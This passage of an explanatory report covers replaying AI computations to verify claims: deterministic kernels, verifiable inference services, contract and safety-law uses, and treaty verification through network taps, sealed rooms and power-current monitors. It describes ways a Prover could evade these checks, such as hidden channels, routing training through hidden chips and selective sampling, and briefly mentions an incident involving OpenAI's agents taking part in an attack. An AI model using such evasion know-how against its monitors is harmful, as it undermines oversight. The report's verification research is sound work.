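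Jiang found less benefit in an experiment with the team behind SkyRL, a reinforcement-learning library. They made the two programs match while training a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics problems, and saw no meaningful improvement in the reward over 50 steps. The benefit probably depends on how badly the programs disagree to begin with.

### Determinism at DeepSeek and Thinking Machines Lab

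*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes deterministic and batch-invariant kernels for training and inference. DeepSeek wanted them for debugging, investigating unstable training and keeping the model's behaviour consistent between stages. If the model's loss suddenly jumps, for example, engineers can rerun the same steps and look for the cause.

DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's standard matrix library, which isn't batch-invariant, with its own. It also wrote two attention kernels. One handles each text on a single processor within the chip, and the other spreads a text over several processors when there isn't enough work to keep them all busy. Both add the numbers in the same order, so a request gets the same result from either one.

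DeepSeek also removed races from training. In the attention calculation, each processor now adds up its own part of the gradient, and the chip combines the parts in a fixed order. DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture of experts, so DeepSeek also had to fix the order in which results from different experts are combined. This is encouraging for replay at large scale, because the published experiments with exact training replay didn't include mixture-of-experts models. But in its account of the kernels, DeepSeek doesn't report how often reruns matched. It calls the overhead "minimal" overall and "negligible" when generating text, without giving a percentage.

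Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* reports that making the company's generating and training programs match bit for bit added less than 5% overhead to the whole system. The model was another large mixture of experts, with 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them used at a time. The company found the match useful for stable training and debugging. For a while, the new kernels were faster than the old ones, because the company had also written faster software for communication between its Blackwell chips.

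### Deterministic modes for other developers

Developers who don't write their own kernels can use software with a deterministic mode. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, describes such a mode in verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning. In this mode, two runs with the same settings should produce exactly the same rewards at every step. It is meant for debugging, checking that a code change hasn't affected training, and making fair comparisons in research.

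The deterministic mode fixes the random seeds, the kernels and the order in which the system handles requests. Training in this mode typically processes 10–30% less data in a given time. The slowdown can be much larger if a second model scores the first model's attempts, because the second model then has to handle them one at a time. Some operations have no deterministic version, and for these the software issues a warning and continues.

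It doesn't work for agents that take several turns, because tool calls take a different amount of time in each run, which changes the order in which requests reach the model. Hu and colleagues consider this variation inherent to such agents. But a Verifier may not need the order to repeat if the Prover records it along with the tools' replies, much as LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey did when debugging parallel programs.

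AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chipmaker's Primus training software, also recommends determinism for debugging and validation. The developer has to keep the number of chips, the division of work between them and the software versions the same across runs. The guide explains why each setting slows training but gives no percentages. AMD's example scripts for mixture-of-experts models turn deterministic mode off because it disables the fast kernels they rely on.

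AMD also tested an eight-layer version of DeepSeek-V4 on its own chips. Even with the deterministic settings on, two parts of the gradient calculation varied between runs. AMD got matching results by turning off many of its optimised kernels and using a simpler attention method. That attention method needs so much memory that it works only on short texts. AMD describes the set-up as a way to check correctness, not to train the model.

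### EigenAI's verifiable inference

EigenAI is a commercial service designed for outsiders to check. Its users include software agents that trade money or settle bets, where a wrong answer could be expensive. The service works like this:

1. The customer specifies the model, software, chip type and random seed.
2. The operator runs the model, signs hashes of the request and the answer, and publishes an encrypted copy of both.
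3. Anyone can challenge the answer before a deadline.
4. A committee reruns the request on the same type of chip, inside trusted execution environments that can decrypt the record.
5. The operator loses its deposit if too few members get the same bytes. At least two-thirds have to agree for the answer to stand.

All the performance figures come from the operator. *EigenAI* reports 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 chips, with no mismatches. If mismatches occur independently, they affect fewer than about one run in 3,300, with 95% confidence. Results never matched between an A100 and an H100, so each chip type needs its own group of verifiers. During testing, the developers found that faulty memory could change the results, and they now require operators to turn on error correction.

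One honest verifier can detect a wrong answer, but punishing the operator takes more than a third of the committee. That many dishonest members could also punish an honest operator, so the design assumes that verifiers holding at least two-thirds of the deposits are honest. It's unclear who would make the challenges. The customer can read the answer but may not be able to tell that it came from the wrong model, and other people see only encrypted data. The design therefore includes random audits, which carry no penalty themselves but can lead to a formal challenge. The paper doesn't report how much a challenge costs or how many have taken place.

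### Why the overhead figures differ

Reported overheads for these systems range from 1.8% to over 60%, partly because the figures measure different things. In one test, Thinking Machines Lab's first kernels increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds, which is 61.5% more time and 38% less throughput, but Hatta describes the 61.5% as lost throughput. Cankaya gives about 20% for the same project, a figure that seems to refer to the matrix kernel alone.

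The table converts the figures into extra running time where possible.

| Source | What it timed | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| EigenAI | Inference, eight requests at a time | 1.8% |
| Thinking Machines, *Interaction Models* | The whole system, with custom kernels | Under 5% |
| Hu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning without a scoring model | 11–43% |
| Jiang | A full reinforcement-learning step on eight H100 chips | 25% |
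| LMSYS | Inference with SGLang | 34% |
| DeepSeek and AMD | — | No figure |

The slowdown also depends on which part of the system is measured. In Jiang's test, generating the attempts took 31% longer and updating the weights took 19% longer. A full step, which includes both and some other work, took 25% longer.

The overhead also depends on the software a developer starts with. EigenAI uses inference software whose main kernels for compressed weights already add numbers in a fixed order, so making it deterministic slowed it down less. Thinking Machines wrote kernels for its own model and chips, while verl has to work with general-purpose software. A developer with skilled kernel engineers can probably keep the overhead to a few percent, but smaller companies that rely on standard tools should expect more.

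### From internal reruns to outside checks

Most of this work makes later verification easier, though few of the developers did it for that reason. If the programs that generate a model's answers and train it produce bit-identical results, a Verifier can use the faster check that processes a whole answer at once and still expect an exact match. Jiang's system also keeps a machine-readable list of every choice that could affect rounding, and compares hashes of the list to confirm that both programs follow it. A Prover could give a Verifier the same list.

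A company that reruns its own training already has the data, checkpoints and chips, and has no reason to deceive itself. DeepSeek's engineers can investigate a jump in the loss without committing to their records beforehand or showing them to anyone. An outsider would need both the commitments and access to the records. They would also have to confirm that the software is repeatable, since Vosti found differences even in deterministic modes.

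The developer also has to leave determinism on, but Hu et al. and AMD both advise turning it off for production training, the training a Verifier would most want to replay.

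## What laws, contracts and treaties could use replay for

So far, no law or treaty appears to require AI developers to make their computations replayable. The case for using replay in institutions rests on legal texts, expert analysis and scenarios, which can show where replay could be used but not how well it would work.

*Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) contrasts a developer that checks its own systems with a Verifier that checks a system someone else controls. The Verifier faces all the same technical problems and also has to allow for deception. How it can respond to deception depends on its relationship with the party it is checking. A client can stop paying a bad supplier and a regulator can fine a company, but no court can force a state to show its records to a rival.

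The table lists the main uses in order of rising distrust.

| Use | Claim | Verifier | Records needed | Consequence of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning contract | The contractor trained the agreed model on the agreed data | The client or its delegate | Hashes from before training, checkpoints, batches | Retraining or a refund |
| Contract for model access | This model wrote these answers | An auditor who has the weights | Prompts, answers, seeds, settings, batch sizes | A refund, or the end of the contract |
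| Safety law | The model got this result in a safety test | An independent auditor or a regulator | The full record of the evaluation | An investigation, and possibly a fine |
| Compute disclosure | The company used this share of its chips for this purpose | An independent auditor | A log of every job, with its code or text | A correction, and liability if the law provides for it |
| Treaty on approved models | These chips ran only approved models | A rival state or joint inspectors | Network traffic, approved weights and software | An inspection, then whatever sanctions the treaty sets |
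| Treaty on training | This run followed the agreed limits | A rival state or joint inspectors | The full training transcript | An inspection, then whatever sanctions the treaty sets |

### What a client could put in a contract

A client and a contractor can agree on replay without a new law. A contract for outsourced fine-tuning could turn the stages of ReplayAudit into obligations and add a few terms. The contractor would have to use a type of chip that the client can also rent, keep every checkpoint until the client accepts the model, and meet a deadline for handing over the records of any step the client draws for checking.

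Secrecy is less of a problem here than in the other uses, because the client often supplies the training data. But if the starting model belongs to the contractor, the client may need an auditor whom both sides trust with the weights. The client would probably also pay more, since deterministic training is slower.

A client that rents access to a model needs to know which model answered. Even if the developer is honest, a routing service could swap in another model to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the text, as Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes. The contract could therefore include a hash of the weights, require the provider to log the seed, settings and batch size for every request, and let an auditor choose, after the answers have come back, which requests to replay.

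Very few replays would be enough to deter fraud. Suppose the provider secretly answers a tenth of the requests with a model that costs half as much to run. This saves it 5% of its computing costs. An auditor who replays 30 random requests a month has a 96% chance of catching it. If the provider swaps only 1% of the answers, the chance falls to 26%, but it saves only 0.5%. If it had to refund the month's fee when caught, its expected loss would still be about fifty times its gain, even if it spent the whole fee on computing.

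The contract also has to define what counts as a mismatch, or the provider could dismiss every failed replay as rounding. The contract could require a second replay on another machine, to rule out a fault, and then send the dispute to a referee under a procedure like Verde's. EigenAI already sells inference on roughly these terms, with the operator's deposit as the penalty.

### What safety laws ask for

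Safety laws mostly require developers to publish descriptions of their precautions. Replay could test some of these descriptions, but only if the developer has kept the right records and somebody has the authority to ask for them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

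Suppose a developer reports in its summary that its model refused 98% of requests for help with biological weapons, and a replay of the same test gives 80%. California's attorney general would have strong evidence that the statement was false. The developer might still avoid a penalty, because SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and a mismatch doesn't show intent. More often, the test couldn't be replayed at all. SB 53 doesn't specifically require developers to keep seeds, software versions and transcripts, and most of the evaluations that Qin and Tong examined lacked the necessary records.

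New York came closer to requiring such records. Its RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required developers to keep enough detail about their safety tests for third parties to replicate the procedure. That would not have ensured exact replay, because two people can follow the same procedure and get different scores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

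Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on who may audit AI systems (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the state must start certifying them by January 2028. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a Californian standard while national and international ones were still developing.

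Both laws define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Financial auditors also assess internal controls, and international auditing standards list "reperformance", in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure, as a way to gather evidence. An AI auditor could treat record-keeping as the control and replay a sample of evaluations to see whether the control works. The definition doesn't seem to rule this out, but it doesn't require it either.

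Someone also has to pay for the computing. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the evaluation organisation METR used about $400,000 of credits to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $400,000 would pay for replaying Open-1B's whole training run about six times, but only about 1% of a run the size of Marin's at the same slow speed. An auditor that can't afford to replay even a small sample has to ask the developer for help, and a developer that supplies the machines could interfere with the replay.

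### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is unusually explicit about reproducibility. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose large-scale risks, its safety chapter requires signatories to run reproducible evaluations, in which the same data, code and conditions should give consistent results. Consistent results need not be identical, so a tolerance check would probably be enough.

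Signatories also have to give the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office could replay them, but if a developer had altered a tenth of its answers, five random samples would include an altered one only 41% of the time. The developer also picks the samples, so a dishonest developer could leave out every altered answer. To have a 95% chance of finding an altered answer, the AI Office would need to pick about 29 samples at random from records that the developer had already committed to.

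Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations including supplying misleading information. According to Stan, the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026 to advise on these models.

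A regulator that wanted replay could start by asking for better records. It could require developers to commit to the weights and the test before an evaluation, and to keep every item that Tang's proposal lists for permanent, public transcripts. American states may have less time to try this. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a national AI standard that would override some state laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

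### Checking what a company's chips are for

A safety test concerns one model, but some people want audits of everything a developer's chips do. In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing", which means deliberately delaying more capable AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

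The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, proposed in November that, as a first step, companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Independent auditors would check the reports. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any rule about pacing depends on such reports. A company could get around a ban on large training runs, or on using its newest model for research, by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

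Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how the reports would work in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The company would log every job with its chip-hours, the type of chip and who ran it. It would also log the model and number of tokens for inference, and the code and datasets for research. It would then add up the computing power in each category and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In one example, 64% of the computing power goes to making AI more capable and 19% to customers.

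Replay could test individual entries in that log. Suppose an entry records that a company used 1,000 chip-hours to serve customers and its model processed 3 billion tokens. The auditor replays 300 random requests, and they all match. The auditor also times the model on the same type of chip and finds 3 billion tokens should take only about 600 chip-hours. The text is genuine, but the company has to explain the other 400 chip-hours. There may be an innocent reason, such as chips sitting idle between requests, or the company may have used the chips for something else.

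Some entries in Dean and Larsen's log would be impossible to replay because the log leaves out the transcripts of requests from customers whose data the company has promised not to keep. A company could hide research by labelling it as confidential customer work.

Replaying a job also doesn't show which category it belongs in. It can confirm that a company ran a certain experiment, but someone still has to judge whether the experiment made AI safer, more capable or both. Dean and Larsen admit they can't define the boundary precisely. They think extra checks could limit the error in a disclosure to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company under a 15% cap on capabilities research could be using 21%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

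One proposal is to publish the disclosures under SB 53 at first, then move them into documents that carry real liability, such as a company's financial reports. An executive who signs a financial report has a strong reason to find out whether it is true, so companies might start replaying samples of their own logs.

A narrower proposal would suit replay better. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that developers file a hash of each new checkpoint with an auditor, then wait before using it for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. A hash alone can't show which checkpoint the company's staff are using, but an auditor could check by rerunning a sample of their requests with the weights that have completed the wait.

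The comparison would have to be exact, because two checkpoints a few hundred steps apart may give nearly the same answers.

### What treaties would need to verify

Methods that work on companies may not work on governments. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control how people use trained models. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but the paper rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

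Even so, the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists several things that are possible to verify now or in the near future. They include how much computing power a country has, where it is, whether it goes to training or inference, where training data came from, and whether developers have complied with safety evaluations. Amodo, a company working on verification systems, gives three examples of claims that two countries might need to check, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*:

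- These chips are only doing inference.
- They are serving a specific model that has passed certain evaluations.
- Training is following agreed code and data.

Replay could provide evidence for all of them, but the last requires much more of the Prover's records.

In the most detailed analyses, replay has a limited role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, divides verification into checks on declared and undeclared computing. Replay applies to declared computing, where a state has to show that its models and outputs were produced as it says and have the required properties, such as a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Undeclared computing requires other methods, because the other states have to confirm that every known data centre is accounted for and that there are no hidden ones.

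Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. Some layers rely on security features inside the chips, some on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and others on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Recomputation helps most with the monitoring devices. A device can record the inputs and outputs of a group of chips, but only a rerun shows that the declared program turns those inputs into those outputs. Baker and colleagues also warn that a state can fully comply with a technical rule that does nothing for safety.

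In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how hard states would be to check, but still conclude that many agreements are verifiable without speculative technology, some of them with existing hardware. Rules on AI work in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One scheme is to build special-purpose verification hardware and install it in the data centres. They discuss this as a form of verifiable confidential computing, which would let a state show that it had followed a rule without revealing its work. Replay could do the checking inside such a system, but it wouldn't find data centres that lacked the hardware.

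Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are less optimistic about the technology, but their approach also relies on it less. They treat rerunning workloads as one of many mechanisms, which also include limits on how fast chips can communicate. They argue that physical access can often replace a technical tool that doesn't exist yet. If inspectors can walk through a data centre and examine the cabling, for instance, a treaty could take effect before replay works perfectly. This replaces a technical problem with a political one, because governments must agree to admit foreign inspectors.

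### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, shows how a treaty might use replay. It describes the group's "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and to delay its development until 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that governments will follow it.

The two countries first have to find the chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by someone who wrote parts of the scenario, gives the group's estimate that the countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because customer records show who bought them and large data centres are hard to hide. The countries would move these chips to licensed data centres that both can inspect.

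Plan A then uses replay to confirm that these data centres run only approved models:

1. The two countries agree on a list of approved model weights and inference software.
2. Devices on the network cables record what enters and leaves each rack of chips.
3. The Verifier picks some of the recorded outputs at random.
4. A separate server runs the approved software and weights on the recorded inputs and compares the results.

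Chips secretly training a model have to send out gradients or new weights, and an approved model wouldn't produce these from the recorded prompts. Chips running an unapproved model would produce different outputs. The list of approved software matters because a replay only confirms that a program ran. If the Prover could choose any program, it could submit training code and pass.

The Verifier can catch false answers by replaying a small sample. If a data centre produces ten million answers a day and one in a thousand is false, replaying 1,000 random answers a day gives a 63% chance of catching at least one false answer on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. This assumes that the taps capture all the traffic, so Plan A adds other barriers, such as removing the fast connections between racks that training normally needs and erasing the chips' memory from time to time.

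Replay in licensed data centres does not cover the 1.5% of chips that a country might have hidden. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with those chips, which is one reason the plan has a deadline.

Plan A also includes what the group calls total research transparency. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, sums this up as letting everyone see what any AI researcher can see, including training code. If governments accepted that, most of the secrecy that makes replay difficult would disappear. They would still need checks, because published code doesn't show which code the chips ran.

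It is much less clear what would happen after a mismatch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how governments would see each other's computing but contains no decision procedures, and is therefore only half a deal. This gap is serious for replay because a failed check may only reflect a hardware fault, and the scenario includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's chips. The two countries would need to agree in advance how many failed replays justify an inspection, who carries it out, and how long the accused side has to explain itself. They would also need milder penalties than destroying a data centre, because a threat that nobody would carry out over one bad result doesn't deter small violations.

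The equipment doesn't exist yet either. *Introducing Plan A* says it would take one or two years to get ready, but its author has recommended grants to organisations working on it, so the estimate isn't disinterested. The field is small. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that about 40 people attended what the report calls the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties. Some groups want governments to start preparing now. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China on AI to prepare verification measures. The institute behind *A system overview* has drafted a design in which the Verifier later challenges random parts of the recorded traffic.

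### Whether to verify inference first

The AI Futures Project recommends starting with data centres that only do inference and adding verified training later. Lui (2026) writes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that interest in this approach seems to be growing among people who work on verification.

Inference is easier to replay than training. The Verifier can load the approved weights once and use them for every check, and even a very long conversation takes up only a few megabytes. To replay training for a model the size of Marin's, the Verifier would need a checkpoint of about 5.4 terabytes for each segment it sampled. Inference is also simpler to judge, because any change to the weights is a violation, whereas in training the Verifier has to decide whether the data and code behind each change were allowed.

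Verifying inference could also make a pause in training less disruptive. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert who surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), says the tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verified inference would let the data centres reopen, so hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models.

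*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that even rough measures could delay training. One is to recompute outputs thoroughly enough to limit hidden communication to less than 0.01% of the channel's capacity. Another is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes. The author guesses that any one of the proposed measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that inventing a way around them would take at least a year unless AI was rapidly speeding up research. This exception matters because governments are most likely to want a pause when AI is rapidly speeding up research.

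Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into verifying inference, but doesn't consider that work useless or call for everyone to move to training instead. In Lui's comparison, verifying training is arguably harder but would allow some training to continue, while verifying only inference supports a complete pause.

A complete pause on AI training would stop a developer from retraining an approved model to remove a dangerous flaw, or a hospital from adapting a model to its own records. A government that wanted to keep these options might refuse to sign a treaty requiring a pause, or sign and then leave. If diplomats have no way to verify limited training, they can't offer such a government a treaty that allows it.

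Stopping training also doesn't stop AI from becoming more capable. Ansari notes that capability increasingly comes from how people use a model, for example by giving it more time to reason or building it into a system of agents. A country could comply with an inference-only treaty and still keep getting more out of its approved models. It could also use them for AI research to prepare for the end of the pause.

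Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because most of the computing often goes into generating a model's attempts, which is inference. A country could generate attempts openly with an approved model, send the text to its hidden chips and do the much smaller job of updating the weights there. Every attempt would pass a replay. The list of approved weights limits this trick. The country couldn't load the updated model back into a monitored data centre, and the old model's attempts become less useful as the new model grows more different from it.

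Despite these objections, inference is the sensible place for engineers to begin, because the exact replays of training so far cover models far smaller than those a treaty would have to handle. The objections are better arguments against making a treaty depend on inference verification for long. An agreement that started with inference should include a date or a technical test for moving on to verified training. Otherwise, whichever country was ahead when training stopped would have little reason to help build the tools that would let its rival resume training.

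## Obstacles when the checker is another organisation

A client, regulator or rival state that wants to replay a Prover's work needs records, chips and software that the Prover may not want to hand over. Researchers have proposed solutions to most of the problems this causes, but engineers have built very few of those solutions.

### Who owns the replay server

Replay requires the material that a Prover most wants to protect: its weights, code, training data and customers' conversations. In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could check AI systems without full access to them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' report, lists secrecy as a recurring theme and says that tools for such checks are unlikely to see real use without strong guarantees of it, particularly between countries.

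The replay can run on hardware that the Verifier trusts, probably because the Verifier supplied it. The Verifier then knows which program and weights produced an output, and can compare them with an approved list, as in Plan A. Without a list, the Verifier has to read the code to decide whether the program does inference or training, which is hard if the code is complicated or deliberately obscure.

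The Prover worries that the Verifier has built in a hidden way to send secrets out. Restricting the server's connections protects the weights because they are so large. At 1,000 bits per second, a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years to leak through a hidden channel. But a two-page description of a new training method or a customer's private conversation would take less than a minute.

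The other option is to use hardware that the Prover trusts. The Verifier sees only hashes of the inputs and outputs, and the Prover's server shows that it can turn the inputs into the outputs. No secrets leave the Prover's control, but the Verifier doesn't know what program the server ran.

| | Server the Verifier trusts | Server the Prover trusts |
|---|---|---|
| What the Verifier learns | Which program and weights produced the output | That some program can produce the output, how much data went in and out, and how long it took |
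| What the Prover risks | Leaks of weights, methods or customers' data | Very little |
| What the Verifier risks | Misjudging code that it can read | Accepting a program that it has never seen |

### Limiting what lies behind each output

A Verifier may be able to rule out training without reading the code if it can limit how much data and computation go into each output. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) argues that inference naturally stays within such limits and that frontier training can't.

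The Prover first commits to a fixed package containing the model's weights and the inference code. It should then be able to reproduce any output from that package with a small amount of input data and computation. The Verifier sets a maximum size for the input, the output and the computation, then picks outputs at random and has the Prover's server reproduce them within those limits.

A very long request, of a million tokens, takes up about 2 megabytes. The final weights of a model trained on a trillion tokens depend on a million times as much data. A single training step uses far less data, but it also depends on the state left by the previous step, and this state isn't in the fixed package. For a model with one or two trillion parameters, that state, which consists of the weights and the optimizer's values, takes up 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times as much as the request. The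 Verifier can therefore set limits that are generous to ordinary users but far too tight for training.

Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre couldn't pass their checks while doing a frontier training run, even with a training algorithm designed to evade them. The argument is theoretical and would be more convincing if skilled engineers had tried and failed to beat the checks. The method is also narrower than an approved list. It can show that a data centre isn't training a frontier model, but not which model it is serving or what people are using it for. Each time a company updates its model, it needs a new package, which brings in terabytes of data that the limits don't cover, so the two sides would have to agree how often the company may update.

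Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a method that doesn't use replay. The data centre divides its chips into small groups called pods, and a device limits each pod's connection to a rate that is enough for inference but too low for frontier training. A router sends each request to a random pod, which makes it harder for the pods to work together. At 10 megabytes per second, for example, a pod could send a lot of text, but it would need 28 hours to send one full gradient for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. The Prover reveals almost nothing, but the Verifier can't confirm any particular answer, so the method couldn't be used to check a safety test.

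### Recording everything that crosses the cables

Replay can confirm the work that a Prover declares, but the Prover might not have declared all of it. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), deals with this by recording all the traffic first and choosing what to check later. The system works like this:

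1. Devices called network taps copy and hash all the data that enters or leaves a group of servers. Nobody can reprogram them, and they don't interpret the data.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so both parties receive the same hashes. The Prover calculates the hashes again from its own copy of the data, to make sure that the taps sent nothing else.
3. The Prover keeps the data and writes a list of what it contains, such as a particular request and its answer.
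4. The Verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The Prover sends the matching data to a sealed room inside its own data centre.
5. At least three sets of machines in the room check the data against the hashes, rerun the work and test whether it followed the rules. The Prover trusts one set, the Verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
6. If all three agree, a short result leaves the room. When the work passes, this might be only the hashes that the Verifier asked about.

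The room needs three sets because rival states are unlikely to agree on a chip that they both trust. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such chips and succeeded only with extremely simple ones. They also built machines that examine a warhead and report only a pass or a fail, and the sealed room follows the same principle.

Even a single party may be unable to secure a chip fast enough to run a large model. Each set therefore pairs a simple device that its owner trusts with a fast chip that nobody has to trust. The device gives the chip the inputs but withholds the output that the Prover claimed, so the chip can't fake a match. The device then compares the two outputs itself.

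*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the taps, where processors from parties that distrust each other check each other's hashes.

This arrangement combines the two kinds of replay server. The Verifier's machines see the secrets, but the Prover inspects everything they send out. The room still has to be much more secure than the rest of the data centre. A hidden channel of a few kilobits per second out of the main servers would be too slow to help much with training, but even a few bits could matter if they came from machines that had read the Prover's secrets. The room might need only three racks, which makes it easier to guard. The Verifier's machines could also leak one bit by disagreeing with the others on purpose, so the parties have to limit how many such disagreements they tolerate.

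The taps cover only data that crosses the boundary, so they could miss other work a chip does between requests. The draft adds two checks for this. One compares the declared work with what the chips could have done in the time. The other fills the servers' memory with random data, leaving no room for anything else, and requires the servers to return random pieces of it before a deadline. Cankaya estimates that the memory check would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for its disks.

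*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar comparison for whole data centres. Operators would keep a register of their jobs and show that enough of the available chip-hours went to work other than a large training run. A data centre that both sides trust would rerun some of the jobs to confirm they happened.

Taps are harder to use for training than for serving a model. A few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves, so a tap on that group only has to handle text and some files. In training, chips across the whole cluster exchange gradients, so either the monitored group has to include the entire cluster or the taps have to sample internal cables that carry far more data.

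None of this helps with a data centre that the Verifier doesn't know about. When a reader of the draft raised this, Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important, but considered it outside the scope of the design and more political than technical.

### Measuring the power supply

A sensor outside the chip can look for undeclared work without reading the chip's data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the current in a cable, to record 23.4 hours of a graphics chip's supply current while the chip was idle, training or doing inference. It then fitted a statistical model only to the current recorded during permitted work (idling and inference). The monitor raises an alarm when the current stops looking like permitted work, so the Verifier doesn't need examples of cheating.

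The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson had disguised the training in one of five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate would be too high for a large data centre. If 10,000 chips each had a monitor like this, the Verifier would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. The real rate could be several times higher or lower, because the estimate is based on only one alarm. The monitor would probably be most useful for deciding what to replay. The Verifier could use an alarm to identify the chip and the time, and the Prover would then have to produce a record of that chip's work for those seconds.

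Current measurements are also too coarse to reveal much about a model. The AViD report describes this as a possible advantage for checks between countries, where fears of leaking commercial secrets are strongest.

The monitor depends on a good recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left the idle periods out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the declared idle time, so the mistake was obvious. A corrupt recording is more dangerous, because the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarms on declared work. The Verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording, and presumably repeat it whenever the permitted work changed.

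### The cost of replaying and storing

Suppose the Verifier has a server with 1% of the data centre's computing power, but needs ten times as much computing as the Prover to do the same work, perhaps because it has to imitate the rounding of another company's chips. It can then replay 0.1% of the work, or one computation in 1,000. A Prover that falsifies 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of getting caught, and one that falsifies 3,000 has a 95% chance. A large data centre may produce millions of answers a day, so even a small server can probably catch a Prover that falsifies a small fraction of them.

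The factor of ten is optimistic if the server has to emulate the chips, because Hawkeye's unoptimised simulator slows computation by far more than that. MIRI's sealed room also needs three sets of machines to repeat each check, so the same hardware could check only one computation in 3,000.

Replaying a sample may take less computing power than making the Prover's work repeatable. If deterministic software slows the whole data centre by 5%, the lost computing power is five times what the replay server uses. Cankaya suggests recording the batch size instead, which avoids most of this loss.

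For training, the Prover also has to store checkpoints. A run with 1,000 checkpoints of 10 to 20 terabytes each needs 10 to 20 petabytes of storage, which would cost $200,000 to $400,000 a month at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month. A company that can afford to train a model of that size can probably afford the storage, but it may not want to keep 1,000 sets of valuable, secret weights until the Verifier has finished.

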